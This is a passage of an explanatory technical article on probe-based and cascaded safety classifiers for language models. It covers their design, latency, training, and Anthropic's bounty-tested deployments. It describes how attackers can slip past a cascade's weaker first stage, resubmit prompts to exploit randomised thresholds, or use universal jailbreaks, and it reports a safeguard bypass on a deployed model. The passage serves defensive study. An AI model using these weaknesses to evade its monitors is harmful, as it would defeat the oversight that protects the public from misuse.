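A cascade can also use the probe's score in the final decision instead of discarding it after the first stage. The simplest way is an ensemble, which combines two scores into one. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues take a weighted average of the values that each classifier computes before the sigmoid function:

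z = α · z₁ + (1 − α) · z₂

The tests covered three pairings of the probe, the Haiku 4.5 classifier and a classifier about a third of Haiku's size. The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through the fewest attacks, far fewer than either did alone. Combining the two language-model classifiers helped only modestly, although that pair costs more to run.

The researchers chose the best α for each pair on the test set, which makes the ensembles look slightly better than they would on new attacks. The effect is probably small for the probe paired with the Haiku classifier, because equal weights worked nearly as well. All three pairs had the same advantage, so the comparison between them is reasonably fair.

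To find out why the probe helped more, the team compared how the classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two language models. The team concludes that the probe uses signals that complement those the language models use.

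The lower correlation may be due to the probe's underlying model rather than its use of activations. Both its activations and its training labels came from Claude Sonnet 4, and a text classifier based on Sonnet 4 might differ from the Haiku classifier just as much. Separating these explanations would require comparing the probe with a language-model classifier built from the same model. The distinction matters little to a provider, since the probe is by far the cheapest way to get a second assessment.

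To keep the compute savings, the production system averages the scores only for escalated cases:

final z = 0.55 · (probe's z) + 0.45 · (Haiku classifier's z)

Suppose the probe gives an escalated exchange a z of 4 and the Haiku classifier gives it −1. Their weighted average is 2.2 − 0.45 = 1.75, which the sigmoid converts to a score of 0.85. The Haiku classifier alone would have scored the exchange 0.27. Averaging therefore lets a cascade with one threshold catch some attacks that the larger classifier would miss. The larger classifier can still clear an exchange when the probe's z is high, but only if its own z is strongly negative.

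McKenzie and colleagues average the two classifiers' scores after the sigmoid, with equal weights. This works well only if the scores have a similar scale. If one classifier's scores all lie between 0.4 and 0.6 while the other's range from 0 to 1, the second will determine most of the results. A developer can check for this on validation data and rescale the scores if necessary.

### Harmful cases that the probe clears

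The main weakness of a cascade is that the larger classifier never processes cases the probe has cleared, so the system can't catch more attacks than the probe escalates or flags. If the probe escalates 90% of attacks and the larger classifier catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%.

This limit matters most when attackers adapt, because they only need a low score from the weaker first classifier to get past the cascade. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that even a slightly worse first stage could give attackers a significant advantage if attacks against it are easier to find. Measuring that advantage requires people to attack the whole cascade, as testers later did with Anthropic's production system.

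A high first threshold makes the problem worse. The system treats everything below it as harmless, so it misses attacks just under the threshold that the probe alone could have caught with a lower one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that a cascade with such a threshold can be less accurate than its first stage alone. Among other improvements, they suggest adding the first stage's score to the final score and letting the first stage decide clear cases, both harmful and harmless. The later Anthropic and Google cascades use these methods.

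A probe that keeps running while the host model writes can escalate a request at more than one point. In Anthropic's production cascade, a request that looks innocent can still go to the Haiku classifier when the answer begins to contain harmful details, so an attacker has to keep the probe's score low through the whole exchange. Kramár and colleagues tested only inputs, so their cascade makes a single decision about each one.

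A provider also cannot easily find out how many attacks the probe has cleared. Suppose a million requests contain 100 harmful ones and the probe clears 10 of them. The provider could send a random 1% of the cleared requests to the larger classifier. At an escalation rate of 5.5%, this would increase the cascade's cost by about 17%, but the sample would include a missed attack only about once in every ten million requests. A provider would learn more from testers who try to get past the probe.

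An upper threshold creates the opposite risk, because nobody checks the cases that the probe flags by itself. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery as high-stakes because it mentioned an "emergency exit". If such a question scored above the upper threshold, it would not reach the language model, which might have corrected the mistake. A provider can reduce this risk by setting the upper threshold very high, or by leaving it out and averaging the two classifiers' scores.

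### Which cases should the probe escalate?

McKenzie and colleagues define uncertain conversations as those nearest the median probe score. They rank all the conversations by score and send the middle k% to the language model. With k = 10, these are the conversations between the 45th and 55th percentiles. The researchers chose the median over a score of 0.5 because the probe was poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.5 did not correspond to a 50% chance that the conversation was high-stakes.

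This method suits the test sets, where half the conversations are high-stakes, so the median is near the boundary between the two groups. In real traffic, the median request is harmless and usually looks harmless. If a million requests again include 100 harmful ones, and the probe ranks all 100 in the top 5%, then with k = 10 the language model would process 100,000 ordinary requests from the middle of the ranking and none of the harmful ones.

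A provider should instead escalate requests whose scores fall within a set range around the threshold at which it would otherwise flag a request. It has to fix that range in advance because it can't wait for a million requests to arrive before ranking them. McKenzie and colleagues also tried escalating cases from the top or bottom of the ranking, but escalating the middle gave the most consistent results on their balanced data. When harmful cases are rare, the top or bottom could easily give more consistent results than the middle.

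Kramár and colleagues choose the two thresholds by working backwards from a system that sends every case to the language model. They sort the cases by probe score and then let the probe take over from both ends of the list:

1. At the low end, the probe can take over cases by calling them harmless. At the high end, it can take over cases by calling them harmful.
2. For each end, the researchers calculate how much the weighted error would change for every language-model call saved.
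3. They extend the probe's share at whichever end adds less error per call, and repeat until the probe handles everything.

The error sometimes falls when cases move from the language model to the probe, because the probe is right about some cases that the language model gets wrong. The result is a list of threshold pairs, each with the lowest error that the method can find for its cost. The calculation weights false flags and missed attacks separately, so a provider that cares more about false flags will get different thresholds from one that cares more about missed attacks. The team also tried a simpler method that escalates an equal range of scores on both sides of the probe's own threshold, but it can't account for such differences between the two ends.

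If a budget falls between the costs of two threshold pairs, the system could pick one at random for each request. Kramár and colleagues point out that this would help attackers, who could resubmit the same prompt until the system picked the pair that let it through. The cascade with the lowest error uses a single pair of thresholds, so it doesn't need this randomness.

### Probes that compute more only when uncertain

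Oldfield and colleagues apply the same principle inside the probe. They extended the linear probe with terms that multiply up to five activations together. At test time, the software adds one group of terms at a time and stops as soon as the score is clear:

1. Compute the linear probe's z and its score σ(z).
2. If the score is at or below a limit τ, or at or above 1 − τ, stop and use it.
3. Otherwise, add the next group of terms to z and check again.

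For example, with τ = 0.1, the classifier stops after the linear probe if a prompt scores 0.97, but if it scores 0.6, the classifier also computes the terms that multiply pairs of activations.

This works only if the classifier is accurate at every stopping point. When the researchers trained all the terms together, the shortened versions were unreliable, so they trained one group at a time and froze the earlier groups. Each new group could then only correct the score from the earlier ones. On Gemma 3 27B, the version that stops early was often about as accurate as the full classifier, while using only slightly more weights per prompt on average than a linear probe.

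Sending only some prompts on to the full classifier saves little compute in absolute terms, and a provider could easily run it on every prompt. With the researchers' settings, each extra group has about 344,000 weights on Gemma 3 27B, so the full classifier has about 1.4 million. It runs once per prompt, on the mean activation vector, and takes about 2.8 million FLOPs. By comparison, Gemma 3 4B uses 6.4 billion FLOPs for a single token.

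The extra terms are therefore worth having only if they improve accuracy, and the average improvement was small. Across the four host models, the full classifier's F1 on the test set was between 0.04 and 1.35 percentage points higher than the linear probe's. The researchers also note that accuracy often did not rise steadily as the classifier used more terms.

The stopping rule also treats scores near 0.5 as uncertain, which doesn't suit providers with strict thresholds. A provider that flags only scores above 0.99 needs the extra terms most for prompts that score about 0.99, but with τ = 0.1, evaluation of those prompts would stop after the linear probe. The provider would have to centre the range of uncertain scores on its own threshold, as in a cascade with a language model.

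Oldfield and colleagues suggest that a language-model classifier could follow the last group of terms. The extra terms could save compute if they left fewer cases for the language model to process.

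## How much delay does each method add?

If a classifier runs on its own chips while the host model processes the prompt, the provider pays for extra compute, but the classifier may not delay the start of the answer. If the classifier has to finish before the host model starts, the user waits for both. Engineers track the time to first token, which is how long the user waits for the answer to begin, and the time between tokens, which sets the speed of the rest.

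### Before the first token

The host model processes the tokens of a prompt largely in parallel, and the same pass produces the first token of the answer. The table shows when each method finishes classifying the prompt and how it keeps up as the model generates the answer.

| Method | Verdict on the prompt | Checks during the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | During the host's own pass or just after it | A new score with each token |
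| Suffix probe or retrained layer | After extra work on the host | Extra work on the host for each check |
| Separate classifier | After at least one pass of its own | At least one pass behind the host |
| Cascade | With the probe's score for most requests, after a second pass for escalated ones | The same |

A probe that reads a middle layer, like Google's, can produce its score before the host model finishes its forward pass, while one that reads every layer, like Anthropic's, has to wait for the last layer's activations.

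A separate classifier doesn't have to delay the first token, because a small one can run in parallel with the host model, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out. A Gemma 3 4B classifier does far less arithmetic per token than a Gemma 3 27B host, so on similar hardware it should finish processing the prompt first. If it had to write out its reasoning, it would no longer be ready before the host, because 128 tokens of reasoning take 1.3 seconds at 10 milliseconds per token.

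Khatri and colleagues describe the probe's advantage with a formula. They add a guard model's time to the host's, but count only the longer of the two times for a probe and its host:

time with a probe = max(host's time, probe's time)

The comparison assumes that the guard and the host run one after the other. If they run in parallel, the total time is that of whichever takes longer.

Suffix probes and retrained layers can delay every request because the host model has to process the added question before the score is ready. The question is short and the host can process its tokens together, so the delay is probably close to the time it takes to generate one token.

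### Average and worst-case delay in a cascade

A cascade delays only the requests that it escalates. As an illustration, suppose the probe escalates 5.5% of requests, as in Anthropic's production system, and the second classifier takes 200 ms, a figure chosen for this example. If the answer waits for the verdict, the average added delay is

0.055 × 200 ms = 11 ms

The 11 ms delay is an average. About 94.5% of requests have almost no added delay, and the rest wait 200 ms. In a conversation with 20 requests, the chance of at least one 200 ms wait would be 68% if escalations were independent. In practice, escalations would cluster in certain conversations, because Anthropic's probe is prone to flagging harmless scientific requests. A chemist might wait on nearly every request, while most users might never notice a delay.

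The provider could avoid the wait by immediately starting the second classifier on every request and discarding the results it doesn't need, but it would lose the compute savings.

*Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own security product, reports delays for a cascade that sends about 10% of requests to a second step. The median delay was 53 ms and the mean was 104 ms, but the slowest 5% of requests took at least 571 ms. The vendor calculated these figures from separate timings of each stage and left out bursts of traffic, which would make the slowest requests even slower. The cascade's first stage also takes much longer than a probe would.

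### Checking an answer while the host writes it

A provider can check an answer after the host has finished it, or check each part as it arrives. *SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for both, based on a guard model that takes 36 ms per check and an average answer of 160 tokens in 16 sentence-length pieces. If the host writes 100 tokens per second, an assumed speed, and the service holds back text until the guard has cleared it, the formulas give these times:

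| When the guard checks | First text appears | Answer is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 1.64 s | 1.64 s |
| After each piece, while the host pauses | 0.14 s | 2.18 s |
| After each piece, while the host keeps writing | 0.14 s | 1.64 s |

The last option adds only 36 ms to the 1.6 seconds of writing, for the final check, because each earlier check finishes before the host has written the next ten tokens. The delay would build up only if a check took longer than the 100 ms the host takes to write them.

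Some guard models score every token. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, measure whether such a guard can keep up by dividing the time r for one decision by the time g the host takes to write one token:

ρ = r / g

extra tokens shown = max(0, ⌈ρ⌉ − 1)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. If ρ is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token. If ρ is 2.5, about two more tokens reach the user before the verdict.

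On Nvidia H100 chips, guard models of 0.3 to 8 billion parameters took between 2.4 and 9.5 ms per decision. Of the host models they were compared with, Llama 3 8B took 9.8 ms to write a token, and the 70-billion-parameter version took 99.2 ms on two chips. On average, every guard made a decision in less time than either host took to write a token. The 8B guard took 97% as long as the 8B host, but no guard took more than 10% as long as the 70B host. Delay is therefore a weak reason to prefer a probe if a provider has a large host model and spare chips for a small guard.

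Missed answers were the more serious problem. In a test on 813 harmful answers, Kavumba and colleagues' 8B guard flagged 92.6% by the end of the sentence labelled as harmful, flagged another 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%. They counted an answer as flagged only after two unsafe predictions in a row, which adds a token of delay but prevents a single odd score from stopping an answer.

Anthropic's exchange classifier scores the answer in batches of tokens. It reuses stored computation from earlier text, so each check processes mainly the new batch. A probe doesn't have to wait for a batch. In a cascade, though, if the probe escalates an answer partway through, the second classifier still has to check it. If that check takes 200 ms and the host model keeps generating 100 tokens per second, it produces 20 more tokens before the verdict. The service can show those tokens and risk exposing harmful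 text, or hold them back and make the user wait.

### Training a probe on unfinished answers

A probe that scores an answer as it grows has to judge incomplete text, but its training labels usually describe complete exchanges. Take two exchanges with the same harmless opening, one of which later turns harmful. The opening has the label "harmful" in one and "harmless" in the other. If the probe gives it a score of p both times, the combined cross-entropy loss at each token is

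−ln p − ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.5. Ordinary training therefore penalises the probe for correctly scoring the opening as harmless, and pushes it towards uncertainty.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues changed the training in two ways. First, they averaged the probe's z over the latest 16 tokens, so that one token with a freak score has less effect:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

They call this logit smoothing, because z, the score before the sigmoid, is also known as a logit. Second, they gave more weight in the loss to the positions that the probe scores as most harmful:

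wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / (e^(z̄₁₆/τ) + e^(z̄₁₇/τ) + … + e^(z̄_T/τ))

loss = w₁₆·ℓ₁₆ + w₁₇·ℓ₁₇ + … + w_T·ℓ_T

Here T is the number of tokens and ℓₜ is the cross-entropy loss at position t, calculated from z̄ₜ. The sums start at token 16, the first with a full window. The constant τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. A very large τ would weight all positions equally.

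Suppose an exchange has 50 positions with a smoothed score of −3, followed by 10 with a score of 4. The table shows the loss under equal weights and under the new weights.

| Label of the exchange | Equal weights | Softmax weights, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.54 | 0.03 |
| Harmless | 0.71 | 4.00 |

With equal weights, the loss is higher if the exchange is harmful, even though the probe found the harmful part. The new weights give the 50 low-scoring positions less than 0.5% of the total, so scoring the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. They also make the loss from a false alarm very high, which suits live use, where one flag can stop the whole answer. If the probe gives every position in a harmful exchange a negative score, the weight goes mostly to the highest of those scores, and training pushes them up.

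When the team tested the probe on stored jailbreak attempts, the version trained with neither change let through the most attacks, versions with one change let through fewer, and the version with both let through the fewest. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse. The team also tried training on the highest score so far, which is closer to how the probe is used live. With that method, only one position at a time contributes to the correction, and the probe let through more attacks even when the team phased the method in gradually.

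Smoothing also adds delay. If token scores jump from −3 to 5 when harmful text begins, the 16-token average takes 7 tokens to rise above 0 and 13 to rise above 3. At 10 ms per token, 13 tokens take 130 ms, far longer than the probe's arithmetic takes.

Kavumba and colleagues instead label unfinished answers by how harmful their likely continuations are. For each position they label, they have four language models write four continuations each of the text so far, then score the 16 results with another guard model. The average score becomes the label for that position, so an opening that usually leads to harm gets a high label before any harmful detail appears. Generating the continuations takes a lot of compute, so in long answers they label later positions more sparsely.

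### Updating the score without rereading the text

After training, Anthropic replaces the 16-token window with the exponential moving average described earlier. With a window, the software has to store the last 16 scores, because it needs the oldest one each time the window moves forward. With a moving average, it stores only one number per conversation, because the previous average already includes every earlier score, with older scores counting less. The software can compare that number with the threshold at every token without also storing the maximum. Anthropic didn't try the moving average in training, because the window was easy to implement and worked well there.

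An attention-weighted probe looks harder to update, since each new token changes the share of the weight that every earlier token receives. Kramár and colleagues show that the software can still update it without going back. Let sₙ be the harm score of token n, αₙ its weight before normalisation, Zₙ the sum of all the weights so far, and Aₙ the weighted average. When the next token arrives:

Zₙ₊₁ = Zₙ + αₙ₊₁

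Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + (αₙ₊₁ / Zₙ₊₁) · (sₙ₊₁ − Aₙ)

For example, suppose the average is −1 and the weights add up to 9. A new token with a weight of 3 and a harm score of 5 raises the total weight to 12 and the average to −1 + (3/12) · 6 = 0.5. Recalculating from all the tokens would give the same result.

The software stores two numbers for each head, A and Z, so ten heads need 20 numbers however long the text is. It stores Z as a logarithm because the exponentials could otherwise grow too large for the computer to represent. The method works for probes with a fixed relevance vector, but not for those with several layers of attention. For the selected Gemini probe, which uses ten-token windows, the software keeps the values for the current window and the highest average so far.

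A plain attention probe takes a weighted average over all the tokens so far. As the sum of the weights (Z) grows, a new token of ordinary weight moves the average less, so the probe reacts slowly late in a long text, while a moving average reacts equally fast at any point.

### Measured times

These methods avoid an extra pass only if the serving software gives the probe the model's activations. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes for errors in tool use, generated answers with vLLM, a widely used program for serving open models. At the time, vLLM exposed only the last layer's activations, so the researchers had to run every prompt and answer through the model again in other software.

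Saving activations can also be slow. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports that saving them "slowed generation substantially" in a research project that stored about 3 terabytes of data. A live probe can discard the activations once it has updated its score. *GateWatch* (2026) describes a system built into the serving software that processes each layer's activations as soon as the layer has run. Several probes can share the results, so the software computes each feature only once.

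*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) has the most useful timings for a provider, because it measured a safety probe while the host model, Ling-3.0-flash, served up to 32 requests at a time. The probe increased the time between tokens by less than 0.5%. When it also scored the prompt, the time to first token rose by 0.9% to 2.3%. Neither increase grew steadily with the number of simultaneous requests.

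*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that reading every layer's activations at the prompt's last token and running a linear probe on them took 0.35 to 0.69 ms on models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The probe predicts whether the model needs a tool, but a linear probe for harm does the same arithmetic. More complex probes take longer. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) tested four neural-network probes for false statements, which took 1.6 to 6.7 ms for a single answer. That delay is negligible compared with the 4.3 seconds needed to write the answer.

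Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, lists times for a probe and several guard models.

| Classifier | Time per prompt | Graphics chip |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, sharing the host's pass | 4 ms | RTX 3070 Mobile |
| Probe, with a pass of its own | 26 ms | RTX 3070 Mobile |
| WildGuard | 50 ms | RTX 3090 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74 ms | RTX 3090 |
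| ShieldGemma | 90 ms | RTX 3090 |

The times aren't directly comparable because the probe ran on a slower laptop chip, but its hosts in the main experiments were also smaller, with at most 1.3 billion parameters compared with the guards' 7 to 9 billion. The 4 ms figure is more relevant for a provider that already runs the host. WildGuard was slower but more accurate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 99.6% of harmful prompts, compared with 79.7% for the probe.

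*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compares probes with separate guard models, using Llama-3.2-3B as the host for both. Its simplest probes added minimal delay compared with serving the host alone. The system needed 6.5 to 7 gigabytes of memory with probes and 8 to 22.8 gigabytes with a separate guard model. However, the guard model had to finish before the host started, which is the slowest way to use one.

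No published test seems to compare a probe with a guard running in parallel, with the same host, hardware and load. The Anthropic and Google papers report savings in compute or price, but no times in milliseconds.

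## What have deployed systems shown?

Anthropic has published detailed results for a cascade with a probe as its first stage. In a month of real traffic, the system flagged about one request in 2,000 and used little extra compute. The evidence that the probe made the system harder to attack is much weaker. In 2026 Anthropic extended the design to cyber misuse, where the system deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Google has put probes into Gemini, and OpenAI runs a cascade that screens conversations by topic.

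### A month of traffic at Anthropic

The production system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It is the cascade described earlier, with a linear probe as the first stage and a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 as the second. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested it in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, recording its decisions on real traffic without acting on them.

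The probe escalated about 55,000 of every million requests, and the system flagged 500. The second stage therefore cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received. Used alone at the same threshold, the probe would have refused about 5.5% of all traffic.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged requests were harmful. If 100 requests in a million were harmful, as in the earlier examples, and the system caught them all, 400 of the 500 flags would be false. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all queries that were flagged, so the false positive rate must be about 0.05% or lower.

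A shadow deployment also can't show how people react to a refusal. Some would rephrase a harmless request and trigger the classifier again, while others would give up, so the rate in live use could be higher or lower.

Anthropic compares the 0.05% refusal rate of its system with a probe to the 0.38% of its original 2025 system, a fall of 87%. The two figures measure slightly different things, since the older one is an increase in refusals, equal to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. A newer version of the original design, without a probe, refused 0.073% of traffic, so most of the improvement came before Anthropic added the probe. The fall from 0.073% to 0.05% is about a third.

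### Four systems compared

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the production system with its three predecessors at Anthropic. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The table combines their summary with the number of attacks on each system, and its last row shows the production system.

| System | Host model in the attack tests | Compute, relative to the first system | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
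|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold reduction in compute mentioned earlier is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four systems. Relative to the first system, the reduction is about 29-fold.

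Anthropic also describes the cost as about 1% of additional compute. This is a share of the host model's compute, while the percentages in the table are shares of an earlier classifier system's compute. If the system in the first row had the same overhead as the original 2025 system, 23.7%, the production system would add

3.5% × 23.7% = 0.83%

which rounds to 1%. The match is partly luck, because the system in the first row is a later version with a smaller answer classifier and a different host model. Anthropic's estimate of 1% is for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, although the production system guards Sonnet 4.5. The host matters because a classifier that adds 1% to one model's compute would add 2% to that of a model half as expensive to run. Anthropic charges less for Sonnet models than for Opus models, so the overhead on Sonnet 4.5 is probably above 1%.

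The production system refused 0.050% of traffic, compared with 0.036% for the cascade without a probe, a difference of about 140 requests per million. The probe may be responsible, since in offline tests it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did. But the systems ran at different times, and probably on different kinds of traffic. The main text attributes the 0.05% rate to the month of shadow deployment, while an appendix attributes all four rates to the first week after deployment.

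The thresholds differed too. For the first two systems, the researchers set thresholds that flagged 0.1% of WildChat. In the language-model cascade, they set the second stage to flag 0.1% when used alone, so the complete cascade flags less than that. They do not say how they chose the threshold for the production system. If it was lower, the system would have refused more requests and stopped more attacks for that reason alone.

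### How the testers attacked the systems

Anthropic measured robustness by paying people to break each system, through a bounty programme run with the security company HackerOne. The testers received eight questions about weapons and tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get answers to all of them. They accessed the guarded model through its API and reported how long each attack took to develop.

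Language models graded the answers in three steps:

1. A model without safeguards answered each question, which set the level of detail to expect.
2. Language models turned those answers into a marking scheme of key facts for each question.
3. Other language-model calls checked how many of those facts the tester's answer contained.

An answer counted as a success for the attacker if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's answer. This is a reasonably strict test for the classifiers, because an attack can count as a high-risk vulnerability even if every answer leaves out much of the detail.

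The researchers compared vulnerabilities per thousand queries because testers put much more effort into some systems than others. They excluded testers who had 5% or less of their queries refused by the classifiers, since these people might have been using the free access for ordinary work. Dividing by the number of queries makes the comparison fairer, but it treats every query as equal effort, although writing a new prompt can take far longer than slightly varying an old one. The production system received 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or almost two per minute, which suggests that testers sent many of them automatically.

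The rules also changed between the second and third systems. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones, with their marking schemes, for practice. It made queries free instead of deducting them from a limited credit balance, raised the maximum reward to $35,000, and paid more for universal attacks and less for narrower ones. The practice material and higher reward should have made vulnerabilities easier to find in the last two systems, which would make those systems look worse than they were. Free queries have the opposite effect, because extra queries that find no vulnerabilities lower the rate. Lower rewards for narrower attacks may also have discouraged testers from reporting attacks that worked on only six questions.

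### Is the probe-based system more robust?

The production system has the lowest vulnerability rate in the table, but that rate depends on a single discovery. At the rate of the cascade without a probe, testers would have found about

198 × 0.00878 = 1.7

vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. If discoveries occur independently at that rate, the chance of finding one or none is about 48%. Chance could therefore easily explain the difference between the two cascades.

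Even the comparison with the first system is uncertain. At that system's rate, the expected number of vulnerabilities would have been 3.7, and the chance of finding one or none would have been about 12%. A standard 95% interval for the production system runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, which includes the rates of all three earlier systems.

There is better evidence that judging the request and answer together improved robustness. The last three systems all do this, and together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. This comparison still mixes different host models and rules, and several vulnerabilities may have come from the same tester or idea, which would make the counts less reliable.

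Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also report that the production system had the longest minimum time to a vulnerability, 30 hours. This is a poor basis for comparison because that system had only one vulnerability, and the shortest of five times will usually be lower than a single time even if the systems are equally hard to break. The average time for the cascade without a probe was 33 hours, slightly longer than the production system's 30. The one universal attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

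No tester found an attack that got the production system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. That is encouraging, but a bounty programme can miss attacks. Nobody in the programme broke the cascade of two language models on all eight questions either, yet expert testers outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the research group FAR.AI also tested versions of Anthropic's system, but the paper does not give their results separately.

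Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than external classifiers because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. The attack tests do not show whether this is true. An attacker may target either stage of a cascade, and the researchers do not report which stage failed in the one successful attack. They also did not have testers attack the probe alone, so the results do not show whether probes withstand the direct attacks that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned about earlier.

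An attack that gets past the classifiers can also make the host model's answers less reliable. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while using two attacks that had worked on the first system. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The researchers are not very reassured by these losses, because the large difference between the two suggests that people could find other attacks that reduce accuracy less.

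During development and testing, the team found that bugs in the software around the classifiers could act as effective jailbreaks. They conclude that a provider has to test the complete system in the environment where it will run, since even a perfect classifier is useless if the software doesn't apply it correctly. A probe may add to this risk because it depends on the host model's serving software to deliver the right activations for every token.

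### From weapons to cyber misuse

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, describe a growing use of classifiers against cyberattacks. In April it released the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that only vetted partners could use. According to *Section 3*, an outside summary of the card's cybersecurity chapter, Anthropic used probes to monitor three categories of activity, including prohibited uses.

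In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and gave selected partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models lists new classifiers for four topics: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and the development of advanced AI. Anthropic added these to the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that it already used on recent frontier models.

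When a request to Fable 5 is flagged, the service can notify the user and send the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Fable 5 can also be set to refuse flagged requests, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* (2026). With the fallback, a user whose harmless request is flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though from the less capable model. The fallback also keeps Fable 5 from helping an attacker whose request is flagged.

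Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because the classifiers detected the tasks and switched to that older model. This is evidence that the classifiers recognise openly stated hacking tasks. It is weaker evidence about disguised requests, which Anthropic examined in separate attack tests.

In a later post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic explains that it trains the cyber classifiers to distinguish four categories of use.

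| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Blocked until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Often allowed, but a large fraction blocked |
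| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allowed, apart from false alarms |

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software vulnerability. The second category is the hardest to handle fairly, because a security professional's authorised test can look exactly like an attack. No classifier can tell them apart from the text or the activations if the deciding fact is who has permission. Anthropic deals with this partly through verification, offering approved cyber defenders exemptions from some of the blocks on Claude Opus 5.

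### A deliberate margin of false alarms

Anthropic reported the low refusal rate of its weapons classifiers as an achievement, but it took a different approach to cyber misuse on Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

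The margin is in effect a lower threshold, which gives the provider some protection when a jailbreak only partly works. An attack that slightly lowers a request's score may get a borderline task past the classifier, but clearly harmful tasks still score far above the threshold.

Despite the margin, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. The order barred access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality.

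Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that the task was among the borderline requests it blocked as a precaution. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic writes that researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

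The episode illustrates an advantage of separate safeguards, since Anthropic took less than three weeks to change what the service would block by training a new classifier. However, the 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say by how much.

Zvi Mowshowitz, an outside commentator, writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) as though Fable 5's classifiers make it fall back to Opus about 5% of the time. He argues that Anthropic should work to reduce this to 1% and then 0.1%. A 5% rate would be a hundred times the 0.05% from the shadow deployment, but the comparison is loose because Fable 5's classifiers cover more topics and the 5% may not be a share of requests.

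### Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1

Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 confirms that the company uses the same two-stage design against cyber misuse. A probe checks all traffic, and the system combines the probe's judgement with that of a fine-tuned language model. Anthropic writes that these safeguards resemble those of Fable 5, so Fable 5 probably uses the same two stages.

The training data differ from those of the weapons classifiers. Anthropic began with examples of harmful cyber exchanges, added versions that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most, and then repeatedly added new attacks from automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, using software tools over many steps, because these could allow misuse on a large scale. Such sessions can be much longer than an ordinary conversation, so the method of combining token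 scores is especially important.

Opus 5 also blocks a narrower range of requests than Fable 5 did at launch. It allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, because defenders do this routinely. It still blocks them from doing so in compiled programs, because people who lack the source code are more likely to be attackers.

Anthropic tested the effect of this change in three ways:

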